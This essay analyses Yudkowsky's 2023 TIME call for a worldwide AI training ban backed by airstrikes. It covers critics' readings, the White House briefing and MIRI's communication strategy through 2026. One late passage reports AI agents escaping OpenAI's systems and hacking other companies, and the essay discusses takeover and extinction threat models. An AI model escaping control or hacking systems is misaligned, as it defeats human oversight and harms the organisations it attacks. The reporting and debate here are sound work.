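Yudkowsky agreed that a six-month pause would be better than none, and he respected the people who had signed the letter asking for one, but he did not sign because he thought it understated the danger. The letter focused on AI that competes with humans, while he worried about what happens once AI is smarter than humans. He thought that nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lay, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

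He also thought six months was far too short. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023. He guessed that making a superintelligence safe, even in the minimal sense that it does not kill literally everyone, could take at least half as long. Thirty years is 60 times the length of the pause. The guess is rough, since the time people need to build something is a poor guide to the time they need to make it safe. But even if the work took only three years, a six-month pause would cover just a sixth of it.

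The letter's supporters could answer that they never expected anyone to solve alignment in six months, and that governments could use the time to set up oversight and prepare for a longer halt. Yudkowsky wrote that he would back a six-month moratorium if it were part of a plan for survival, but that no such plan existed.

### Why he called extinction the obvious outcome

Yudkowsky wrote in the article that if anyone built a superhuman AI in conditions at all like those of 2023, the most likely result would be that everyone on Earth would die. He called this "the obvious thing that would happen", not a remote chance. He allowed that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but he thought it would take preparation, new scientific insights and probably a different kind of AI, since today's systems consist of enormous arrays of numbers that nobody can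 interpret.

TIME readers got little of the reasoning that podcast listeners had heard. Yudkowsky compared humanity's chances to those of a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, or of the 11th century fighting the 21st. Like the chess comparison on Bankless, these analogies illustrate how badly people would lose, but not why an AI would be hostile or indifferent. To support that claim, he mostly asserted that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people.

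He also argued that the developers were unprepared. OpenAI's stated plan was to have a future AI work out alignment, which he thought should be enough to make any sensible person panic. He wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all. In his view, regulators would shut the field down the next day if they held it to the standards for a bridge carrying a couple of thousand cars. By his account, many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because they assumed that others would carry on if they quit.

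The word "obvious" also does work in the argument for force, which a small calculation makes clear. Suppose that an illegal cluster would lead to human extinction with probability *p*, and that an airstrike would prevent this with probability *s*. The strike sets off a nuclear exchange with probability *q*, and the exchange kills a share *f* of humanity. Counting only the expected deaths of people now alive, the strike is worth it if

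*p* × *s* > *q* × *f*

If *q* is 10% and *f* is one half, the right-hand side is 5%. A strike that works only one time in ten passes the test for someone who puts *p* at 99%, but someone who puts *p* at 10% needs a strike that works more than half the time. The policy therefore looks reasonable to people who are nearly certain of doom even when enforcement is unreliable, while people with a moderate p(doom) have to ask how well it would work. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent makes striking look better at any value of *p*.

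But *p* here is the danger from one particular cluster. If that cluster has only a 1% chance of producing a superintelligence, *p* cannot be higher than 1%, and the strike fails the test even if it is sure to destroy its target. This is hard to settle if, as Yudkowsky claims, nobody can calculate where the thresholds lie, because then nobody can say which cluster is the dangerous one. A believer in near-certain doom will want to err on the side of striking, but a government deciding whether to risk a war would want a better estimate of *p*.

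### What the ban would cover

Yudkowsky argued that the moratorium on large training runs had to be indefinite because nobody knew how long the safety work would take. It had to be worldwide because an AI that killed everyone would do so wherever it was built. He allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries, both for that reason and because China would need to see that the United States was not using the ban to get ahead. He would have liked to exempt systems trained only on biology, as he also told Patel, but was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

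A reader who commented on LessWrong's copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, thought this strictness was an advantage. Many people on the technology forum Hacker News had suspected that the pause letter was an attempt by companies losing the race to slow down the leaders, but that accusation would be hard to make against a proposal to stop everyone.

The rest of Yudkowsky's plan concerned hardware. Laboratories train their most powerful systems on large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), and governments can count chips and find buildings far more easily than they can track ideas or software. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would have to keep lowering the limit, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. If algorithms became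 twice as efficient each year, governments would have to halve the limit annually, since a fixed limit would allow training runs that were effectively 32 times larger after five years.

On enforcement, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a violation of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should make preventing extinction from AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

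### How critics read the passage

Some readers thought Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept up the research. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who fund or work on AI safety, a reader named Perkins wrote that Yudkowsky was calling for "literal nuclear strikes and great power war".

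The article does not propose a nuclear strike. The only strike Yudkowsky described is an airstrike on a data centre, and people do not usually speak of "running some risk" of a nuclear exchange they intend to start. But he did not say who might start it, and a hasty reader could assume the wrong country. Anyone who had heard him on Bankless had more reason to make this mistake, since he had spoken there of the United States and China using nuclear weapons to stop a Russian cluster. The misreading also appeared on a forum where many people take extinction risk seriously, so hostility cannot fully explain it.

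VICE's headline is fairer than its summary. Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. The ranking follows from his premises that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and a superintelligence would not. Readers who doubt those premises see him as willing to risk billions of lives over a speculation. VICE raised this objection, noting that nuclear weapons already exist and their effects are well known, while a hostile superintelligence may never exist.

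Other critics accused Yudkowsky of endorsing violence in general. Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires, wrote the angriest of these criticisms. *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* quoted the disputed sentences accurately but summarized the plan as bombing "any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters", which presents a last resort as routine policy. Solana also claimed that Yudkowsky preferred a higher risk of nuclear war to the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot. But GPT-4 was already on sale, and Yudkowsky was writing about AI smarter than humans.

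Solana's more interesting argument was about sincerity. He said he had never believed most people who call abortion murder, because people who really thought a factory down the road was killing babies would try to blow it up. Likewise, he argued, people who really expected AI to kill everyone would not just go on podcasts. He ended by warning, "You're going to get someone killed." He did not expect Yudkowsky to take up arms, but he thought some unstable person would take the message literally.

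### What Yudkowsky added on 30 and 31 March

Yudkowsky answered on Twitter, and the copies of the article on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum include his answers as two addenda. On 30 March he defended his frankness about force. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, because people who break it go to jail and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. He added that an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He cited George Orwell, who thought that totalitarian governments win support for brutal policies by describing them vaguely, and the novelist Robert Heinlein, who thought that citizens should not feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who defend their laws. He said he had been open about the force a treaty might require to help critics argue that it was not worth it.

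He would not accept the word "violence", though, because it ordinarily means unlawful force. People who say they oppose violence are not usually calling for an end to taxation, even though taxes are also backed by force. The same is true of housing restrictions, some of which he thinks are wrong. He argued that shooting a city councillor for enforcing them would still harm society, and that the killer would be misusing language to say the councillor had been violent first. He did not claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong, and mentioned John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery, as someone people could defend.

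On 31 March Yudkowsky responded to the reading of his article as a call for nuclear strikes. He had meant that if a country outside the agreement was building a data centre that might kill everyone, the allies should be willing to destroy it even if that country threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He wrote that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him.

He also explained why he had put this in print. He thought both world wars began partly because governments were unclear about what would make them fight. If Britain, the United States and China came to believe that a large Russian cluster could wipe out their populations, he argued, they should say well in advance that they would destroy it, so that Russia would not build it on the assumption that they were bluffing. He thought they should do this even if they were wrong about the danger.

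Critics had pointed out that most treaties, including those on nuclear weapons, bind only the countries that sign them. In the addendum, Yudkowsky agreed that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare its intent to bomb a country outside it. He offered Israel's 1981 destruction of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan, and wrote that he expected everyone to die. But if many people one day decided that they would rather live, he wrote, a coalition of nuclear powers could carry out the plan without waiting for every country to join.

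### What the addenda settled

The addenda refute the claim that he proposed nuclear strikes. They also show that he did not mean to urge private citizens to attack AI companies. Solana's inference from sincerity also fails, because a person can be certain that AI will kill everyone and still see that bombing one laboratory would achieve nothing while the others continued. Yudkowsky made this argument at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a post from April 2026. According to a summary by Askwho Casts AI, which makes audio versions of such articles, he argues that stopping any single company, researcher or national data centre would not change the overall course, so only a global treaty on specialized hardware could work.

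Clarifying the text could not refute Solana's separate prediction that somebody would act anyway. Yudkowsky had a similar fear but blamed it on his critics. In an April 2026 post, he wrote that people who called his treaty "violence" might encourage terrorism. The post followed an attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in which nobody was hurt. The headline of *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) called the accused a "20-year-old AI doomer". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a speaker whose view lies between Solana's and Yudkowsky's. The speaker did not think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community, but said that people can misinterpret arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so the community should work actively to prevent radicalization. None of this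 connects the attack to the TIME article, which had appeared three years earlier.

The strongest objection concerns the use of force against countries that never signed, and Yudkowsky's own defence strengthens it. On 30 March he relied on the difference between lawful and unlawful force, but the next day he cited Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor, which was unlawful. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, pointed this out, although the reader thought Israel had made the right decision. No treaty had sanctioned the strike, and the reader knew of none that allows force against a non-member unless that country attacks first. Governments had feared that nuclear weapons would spread much further than they did, yet they never signed an agreement to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor.

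The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack, or with the authorization of the Security Council. The Council condemned the Osirak strike. It could authorize an attack on a rogue data centre, but Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. In Yudkowsky's example the target is Russian, so Russia could block authorization. His allies would then have to argue that self-defence covers an attack on a data centre, or else act outside existing law. He could reply, as he had already said, that lawful and right are different things, but he would then be defending the strike on its merits rather than its legality. Osirak is also a weak precedent for striking a nuclear-armed state, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

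VICE's best objection was that neither the United States nor China would let the other bomb a data centre on its soil without going to war. It noted that the Pentagon had just shot down a Chinese balloon. If, for example, China gave the United States six months to close OpenAI or face airstrikes, Washington would almost certainly refuse, if only to avoid inviting another ultimatum. It would probably also hide its data centres and speed up the work inside them.

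Yudkowsky's reply that the allies should state their intentions clearly deals with only part of this problem. A clear warning would stop a country from building a cluster in the mistaken belief that nobody would attack, but it would not make the country back down if it thought the danger was imaginary or a pretext for the allies. The allies could also be wrong about what they were bombing. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and a cluster for training a forbidden AI looks from the outside much like any other large data centre.

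The plan also leaves a large gap between tracking chips and sending aircraft. If the major powers were frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI, they could first cut off a defiant country's chips, trade and internet access, and the countries that make advanced chips might well all be in the agreement. Yudkowsky would presumably prefer such measures, since he described the strike as a last resort. But he mentioned sanctions only when listing the possible drawbacks of treaties, so TIME readers saw the airstrike without the steps that would normally come before it.

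Data centres have now been attacked in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, as Hall (2026) describes in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Ukraine therefore bombed data centres in a nuclear-armed state, but the two countries were already at war, and Ukraine was not trying to stop anyone from training an AI. Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine the legal justifications that Russia and Ukraine have offered, which depend on whether a data centre is a legitimate target in an existing war. Yudkowsky's proposal raises the more basic question of whether countries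 at peace may attack one at all.

MIRI kept the demand but softened the wording. Its 2024 strategy update called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium with "actual teeth" and referred readers to the LessWrong copy of the TIME article for the addenda. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to. An off switch would require much the same knowledge of where the chips are, but it would not commit anyone in advance to bombing a country that refused.

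### The question at the White House

The article reached the White House within a day. The official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), is dated Thursday, 30 March. During the briefing, Jean-Pierre referred to the Transgender Day of Visibility, which falls on 31 March, as "tomorrow", which supports the transcript's date over the Friday given in some coverage of the exchange.

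Peter Doocy of Fox News first brought up the pause letter and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, and said that a comprehensive process was under way. Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She repeated that there was a comprehensive process in place.

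He next asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, and she mentioned the process for the fifth time. She said the administration was taking the matter very seriously and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter wanted to ask about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist Russia had just arrested, and apologized for turning to "a little more serious topic".

Yudkowsky had written that everyone would die if somebody built a superhuman AI under present conditions. Doocy dropped that condition and said everyone would die unless there was a pause, which made the forecast sound as if it had a deadline. The question about self-awareness was about a point Yudkowsky had raised only as an aside, saying that none of the danger depended on it. Jean-Pierre did not answer the main question, and the blueprint does not address it. Its five principles cover safe and effective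 systems, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated decisions.

People who shared Yudkowsky's fears compared the clip with *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which astronomers discover a comet on course for Earth and cannot get politicians or television presenters to take it seriously. People laugh at the warning in both, but the film's astronomers can calculate the comet's path, and other scientists can check their work. Jean-Pierre was responding to a quotation from an article published the day before, about a danger that experts dispute, and the man reading it out was partly trying to get laughs. Her reply is therefore weak evidence of how the administration would have treated a forecast backed by a calculation.

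Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* took the subject more seriously than people in the briefing room had. It quoted Yudkowsky's forecast at length, including the condition that Doocy had left out. It also reported that Jean-Pierre's office had passed Fox's follow-up questions to the National Security Council, which had not commented after more than 24 hours, and quoted senators from both parties who wanted some form of oversight.

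Other coverage focused on the joke. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* referred to a "robot apocalypse" and gave the wrong day. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023), in The Independent, made the same mistake and also said Jean-Pierre was responding to a letter from MIRI, when she was talking about the pause letter. Asher quoted the pause letter at some length, but from Yudkowsky's article quoted only the words that Doocy had read out.

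None of the three mentioned airstrikes. People who heard of the article through the briefing learned that an expert expected everyone to die, while those who heard of it through VICE or Solana learned that he wanted to bomb data centres. TIME may have reinforced the second impression by illustrating the article with an animated mushroom cloud on its author page. MIRI reported that the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, but did not say how many people visited it or how many of them reached the enforcement passage.

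## The case for saying it plainly

MIRI did not tone down its message after the laughter at the White House. Over the next fourteen months it changed its leadership, put public communication ahead of research and published its reasons for talking about extinction so bluntly. Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, gave the fullest account of those reasons in its May 2024 communications strategy, which states the objective as "Shut it Down". That document and Bourgon's strategy update from January 2024 make a more careful argument than the one TIME readers saw, with different weak points from those critics attacked in 2023.

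### Research would come too late

The argument starts from Bourgon's statement in the January update that MIRI, after two decades of work on alignment, thought it very unlikely that researchers would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made matters worse, because they impressed some staff more than expected and suggested that a system capable of destroying the world might need few or no new ideas.

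Soares thinks alignment is a normal scientific problem, perhaps somewhat trickier than others humanity has solved. He has called the idea that he considers it uniquely hard one of his least favourite misconceptions of his views. In his view, having to solve it before anyone has spent much time with generally intelligent machines makes it harder, but that would not be enough to destroy his hope. He is less hopeful because almost nobody seems to be working on the hard parts, and he expects most people to see the need only when it is too late. So the premise only requires that superintelligence arrive before alignment is solved.

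A LessWrong user called aysja thought MIRI was giving up too early. By aysja's estimate, only ten or twenty people had ever tried to develop an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists of the late nineteenth century spent decades searching for the ether because they could not give up the idea of absolute rest, which Einstein later abandoned. A field with the wrong concepts looks hopeless until somebody replaces them. This is a good reason to doubt that alignment is beyond human ability, but a weaker reason to expect a solution by any particular date, because nobody can predict when such a breakthrough will come.

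### Only governments could stop the companies

MIRI sought an agreement among the major governments because a laboratory that stopped on its own would leave its competitors to carry on. It had long considered such an agreement so difficult that a technical solution seemed the better hope. By January 2024 it had come to favor the agreement, partly because the public response had been encouraging and partly because it had less hope in research. Bourgon conceded in the update that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but wrote that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed".

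This explains why Yudkowsky would campaign for a policy he expected governments to reject, which puzzled readers of the TIME article. The case for campaigning only required that a ban be more likely than research preventing disaster, even if a ban was itself unlikely. That is easy to accept for someone who thinks research has almost no chance of success.

### Why officials would have to believe all of it

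The usual advice for influencing governments is to ask for something modest and build from there. After Duleba joined MIRI in 2023, people repeatedly told her to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and gain credibility instead of using it up by being weird. MIRI rejected this advice in its 2024 strategy. Duleba wrote that legislators work by trading concessions, and that a law meant to keep humanity alive would come out of that process too weak to do so. She argued that officials would pass and enforce strong enough laws if and only if they understood that misaligned superhuman systems would kill everyone, "including their children".

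If that is right, an advocate who leaves out extinction to get a meeting omits the only thing that could justify the request. The arithmetic of the airstrike passage supports the same conclusion. An official who puts the danger at 10% has good reason to refuse a policy that looks sensible at 99%, so MIRI would not get what it wanted by persuading officials that AI is "risky", however many of them agreed.

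Duleba gave two further reasons for bluntness. First, many organisations were already building coalitions, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, which left a gap for a group that would speak candidly. Second, audiences had grown numb to political speech and knew when somebody was manipulating them. MIRI might be "discounted or uninvited" for a while, but it would keep a reputation for meaning what it said. Yudkowsky gave the same defence when Albergotti asked him about alarmism for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025). He said some people might be put off, but somebody "just has to say what's actually happening" and then see how the world responds.

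Honesty is a reason to speak bluntly even if bluntness wins no votes. Someone who expects nearly everyone to die but speaks in public of "challenges" gives listeners a false idea of what they face and denies them the chance to decide what to do about it.

Whether this strategy makes sense, though, depends heavily on how much a weak law would help. Suppose the chance of extinction is 99%, and a blunt campaign has a 1% chance of winning a halt that removes all of it. That campaign adds about one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival. A moderate campaign with a 50% chance of winning a law that lowers the risk by two points adds about the same amount. The blunt campaign is clearly better if weak laws do nothing, as MIRI tends to think, but worse if they lower the risk by slightly more than two points or make stronger laws easier to pass later.

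Some weak agreements do get stronger. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and later amendments required them to phase those chemicals out. MIRI could reply that the ozone negotiators had years to tighten the treaty and could measure the damage as they went, while there may be no chance to strengthen an AI treaty that is too weak. But MIRI concedes part of the point with its own fallback request, the "off switch", a modest measure that would make a drastic one possible later.

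Duleba's strongest reason is the gap in the market, because it doesn't require bluntness to be the best approach for everybody. A field with dozens of diplomatic organisations may gain more from a blunt one than from another diplomatic one, as long as the blunt one doesn't harm the others' work, as some allies came to fear it would. The claim about private agreement is harder to assess, because nobody outside those conversations can check it. Public statements since then have been mixed. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is a remarkable thing for an employee to say about his own industry, but it is far from a prediction of near-certain doom.

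### What newcomers said

None of this would have mattered if the public had ignored it, and MIRI had expected something worse than being ignored. For years, Duleba explained, its prevailing view was that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite other people and speed them up. Many in the field also kept quiet with friends and family because they expected to be dismissed or didn't want to frighten anyone.

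The TIME article, by contrast, reported that friends had told Yudkowsky that people outside the industry tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then" when they first heard of the extinction risk. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the problem seriously, and it gave him a little hope. By October 2023, Duleba had drawn a general lesson from seven months of media appearances and polling. In the comments under the announcement of its new leadership, MIRI (2023) admitted that it had judged the public by people in tech, on whom the arguments had never worked. People who could try GPT-4 for themselves no longer thought of AGI as science fiction, and Duleba wrote, "I think it's time to freak them out."

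MIRI would say that newcomers are more sensible than experts because they have no salary or scientific reputation riding on AI. But newcomers also haven't heard the counterarguments, and it is easy to say that nobody should build something you have never thought of building. Friends' reactions are also biased, since people tend to be agreeable when a friend is visibly worried. The surveys of the period are a better guide to what the public thought. MIRI learned from the friends only that the subject no longer ended the conversation, but that was enough to act on.

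One reader of the October announcement still worried about drawing attention to the technology, and had held back from helping with a popular book on AI safety for that reason. This person also doubted that public opinion could stop something of such military value. Would public hostility to nuclear weapons in the 1940s have ended the programme, or only hidden it? MIRI thought the calculation had changed. The reader deferred to MIRI but said they were still confused and apprehensive.

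### How the plans changed

The response to Yudkowsky's Bankless interview explains the direction MIRI took better than it explains who was in charge, though his line about a tiny voice shouting into the void makes the response sound like the cause of everything that followed. Bourgon had run MIRI's daily business for years and began a trial as its head in February 2023, the month of the interview. The post became official in June, and MIRI announced the change in October, along with Soares's move to president and Yudkowsky's to chair of the board. Soares wrote that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths until the wider awareness of AI opened up new ones.

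The same announcement introduced two senior hires. Lisa Thiergart, a computer scientist, would manage research, and Duleba, who had led engineering teams at Google before becoming a relationship counsellor, would manage communications. Asked about mistakes, Duleba named the wording about airstrikes in the TIME article, which she had helped edit before joining the staff. She said nobody had anticipated how readers would take it, and that with hindsight they would have made the meaning clearer.

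By May 2024 MIRI had a full plan. Its main audience was officials and their staff, followed by the advisers they rely on, especially those with a background in national security. The general public mattered because elected officials want to please it. Technical readers mattered because only they could hold the arguments to a high standard, which Duleba described as "putting ourselves on trial". MIRI would leave protests to other groups. It would also leave them the demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it believed that by the time anybody could demonstrate the abilities that worried it most, it would be too late.

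MIRI also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous. His time and endurance were already a bottleneck, and MIRI wanted to invest in a different spokesperson. Two projects on Duleba's list, a short book for general readers and a detailed online companion, appeared in September 2025 as Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its supplement.

MIRI acknowledged in its plan that it did not expect to convince a large majority of the people whom officials recognise as AI experts, and did not think it had to. But an official who hears that everyone will die is likely to ask those experts whether it is true. If most of them say it is possible but far from certain, the official can "get it" in MIRI's sense only by trusting MIRI, or their own grasp of the argument, over the experts.

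### Wei Dai's warning about credibility

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, had been telling MIRI since at least 2011 that it was overconfident. His objection to the January update started from Yudkowsky's own claim that civilization could not tell real alignment work from bogus work. If so, Dai replied, officials could not tell that Yudkowsky was right about alignment either, and he asked why the whole public case should rest on Yudkowsky's view of alignment.

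He then described how the strategy might fail. Alignment research might appear to progress over the next few years, and most people would be unable to tell whether the progress was real. Either way, MIRI and everybody associated with it would lose so much credibility that they could not switch to other warnings.

Dai's own numbers show what he wanted to protect. He put the chance of doom through failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeded at about 50% as well, counting as doom any outcome that loses most of the future's potential value. People might, for instance, use obedient machines to lock in bad values. Together these give

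0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

If good news cuts the first figure to 10%, the total becomes 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55, and Dai still has a strong case for a pause. But an organisation that has warned only about failed alignment loses most of its case.

A member of MIRI's staff answered that the institute called things as it saw them. "Insofar as we make bad predictions, we should get penalized for it," they wrote, adding that if alignment made major progress, MIRI should say so and become less confident in a shutdown. They also rejected some of Dai's alternatives on their merits. They argued that telling governments to fear bad people controlling a superintelligence implies that good people could control one, which encourages a race, and that if nobody can control one, the warning is false as well as dangerous.

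This is an admirable standard, and it answers half of the objection. Dai also pointed out that errors in a large campaign would hurt the whole field and might discredit everyone calling for a pause, including people who had never said that alignment was nearly hopeless. MIRI can accept a penalty only for itself. It also can't be penalised for a failed prediction unless it makes predictions that can fail. Matthew Barnett, who works on forecasting AI, praised the candour of MIRI's communications strategy but complained, much as Patel had, that its researchers rarely predict anything distinctive short of the catastrophe. In his view, MIRI had offered to be held accountable for its mistakes, but few of them could be caught in time.

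The staff member's answer to the puzzle about officials was more practical. Officials cannot easily learn that alignment is generations away, but they can learn that nobody has solved it, that researchers disagree about how to, and that many leading figures see a serious chance of failure. *The Problem*, MIRI's later introduction to the subject (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), makes much of its case this way, quoting Hinton's estimates of 10% and then of more than 50%. But those facts support only a serious chance of extinction, and MIRI had based its demand for a shutdown on near-certainty. An official might reasonably accept everything the experts agree on and support only stricter regulation.

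Dai's scenario had not come about by the autumn of 2026. If anything, the opposite had happened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) cites AI agents that got out of OpenAI's systems in May and were hacking other companies by July. Dai's warning therefore remains untested, because it was about what would happen after a run of good news.

### Thiergart's case for technical evidence

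People at MIRI disagreed about who could persuade whom. In her footnote to the January update, Lisa Thiergart, the new research manager, put technical evidence for regulators and laboratories ahead of philosophical arguments for the public. She wanted MIRI to hire more people to do experiments. For at least a year or two, she gave priority to the unanswered question of how regulators could use measurements to set safety standards. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from changing minds inside the laboratories and building a scientific consensus than from regulation.

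Her time frame has nearly run out, and so far she looks right about legislation. At a forum on the subject in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. The companies have moved further. In June 2026 Anthropic supported having a way to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced systems, which is close to MIRI's old request for an off switch. Later that year the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown. Years of public alarm may have made it easier for them to speak, but none of this shows that technical evidence persuaded them.

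MIRI eventually built something like what she asked for, though aimed at a halt. Its technical governance team publishes research on how governments could monitor the computing power that training needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes terms under which countries would stop dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications. The proposal is very different from the airstrike sentence in TIME, and it gives officials a text they can amend. MIRI's 2026 budget includes about $3.2 million for outreach and about $2.3 million for research, which covers most of the governance work.

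Alignment research fared worse. When MIRI parted with its agent-foundations researchers in 2024, a reader of its June newsletter asked what a pause was for, if not to allow time for this kind of work. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research. The question was still awkward for an institute whose leaders said that humanity should build superhuman AI one day, once it knows how. Yudkowsky and Soares's own answer was that smarter humans should solve the problem, but few officials would have recognised that as part of the plan.

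### How MIRI judged the results

In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence but reported promising signs. Coverage of the industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and the book had drawn reviews, though reviewers disagreed sharply. Several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. Conversations with officials felt more productive than a year before, and staff found friends and strangers better informed. These are impressions from people who spend their days talking about extinction, and MIRI was reporting them to raise money. It seems to have known this evidence was weak, because it hoped to hire someone to measure which arguments worked.

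Donors were cautious too. MIRI's appeal aimed for $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million, enough to secure the matching grant on offer. When a prospective donor asked for evidence, a MIRI employee replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the new plans differed from anything the institute had tried, so its past record, apart from the book, was little guide.

MIRI changed its approach in June 2026, when it published *Announcing: AI StopWatch*. StopWatch is a daily news and commentary service that covers jobs, robots, privacy and the flood of low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hoped that readers who don't worry about extinction would come for the other subjects and then listen on the one it cares about most. Its reason for a pause was still extinction, although the wider range of subjects looks like a concession to Wei Dai, who had wanted other reasons. MIRI had not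 softened its demand either, and the same update reported an opinion article in *The Hill* calling on the United States to lead a global halt.

By the autumn MIRI was writing that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It linked this to the calls for a slowdown, to rogue AI incidents and to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Coxon's warning was as blunt as anything Duleba could have asked for, and it spread very widely. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that others had said much the same before him. Bluntness drew far more attention from a departing insider than it had from outsiders, which suggests that who speaks matters at least as much as how plainly they speak.

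In November 2026 MIRI launched its next campaign, donotaccept.ai, which was aimed directly at the public and included a video intended for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. Bourgon said it was meant to show people what AI companies were signing them up for, so that they could refuse. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong critic rcc (2026) doubted that the video would convince anybody new, because it never defined superintelligence and made viewers feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already knew, without explaining why AI would cause it. That is a serious fault given Duleba's strategy, which depends on people understanding the danger. Another user, Caleb Biddulph, thought the video was fine, because plenty of people already distrusted AI companies and had heard the idea that AI might kill them.

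## The TED talk and allies' fear of a backlash

MIRI's reasons for bluntness would apply to any speaker, but in 2023 the speaker was nearly always Yudkowsky. Many people who shared his fears thought he was a poor choice or was handling the job badly. They argued over his TED talk because anyone could watch all of it and its general audience had not come to hear about extinction.

### Six minutes in Vancouver

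The TED conference ran from 17 to 21 April 2023, and its second day included a session on AI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, opened with a demonstration in which ChatGPT suggested a meal, produced a picture of it, drew up a shopping list and tweeted the list. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, then called such systems "shockingly stupid" about common sense, and Gary Marcus asked for global regulation. Next came Yudkowsky, whom Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) described as "a very late add". Chris Anderson, the head of TED, told the audience that Yudkowsky was there to add a more urgent voice, according to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*.

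Yudkowsky said he had more or less founded the field of alignment two decades earlier so that people would be less rushed later, but "I consider myself to have failed." He repeated his complaint from TIME that nobody understands the numbers inside modern AI, and said that some company would still produce something smarter than humanity. His wild guess was that this would take zero to two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

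He expected the result to want nothing that people would recognize as valuable, and to kill them quickly by means they could not foresee, rather than with marching robots with glowing red eyes. He ended by repeating his proposal in TIME for a worldwide ban, including a readiness to risk war over an unmonitored data centre, and said he did not expect the ban to happen.

### What he had to leave out

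He kept two of the five steps he had laid out on Bankless almost unchanged: the comparison with Stockfish and the point that there would be no second try.

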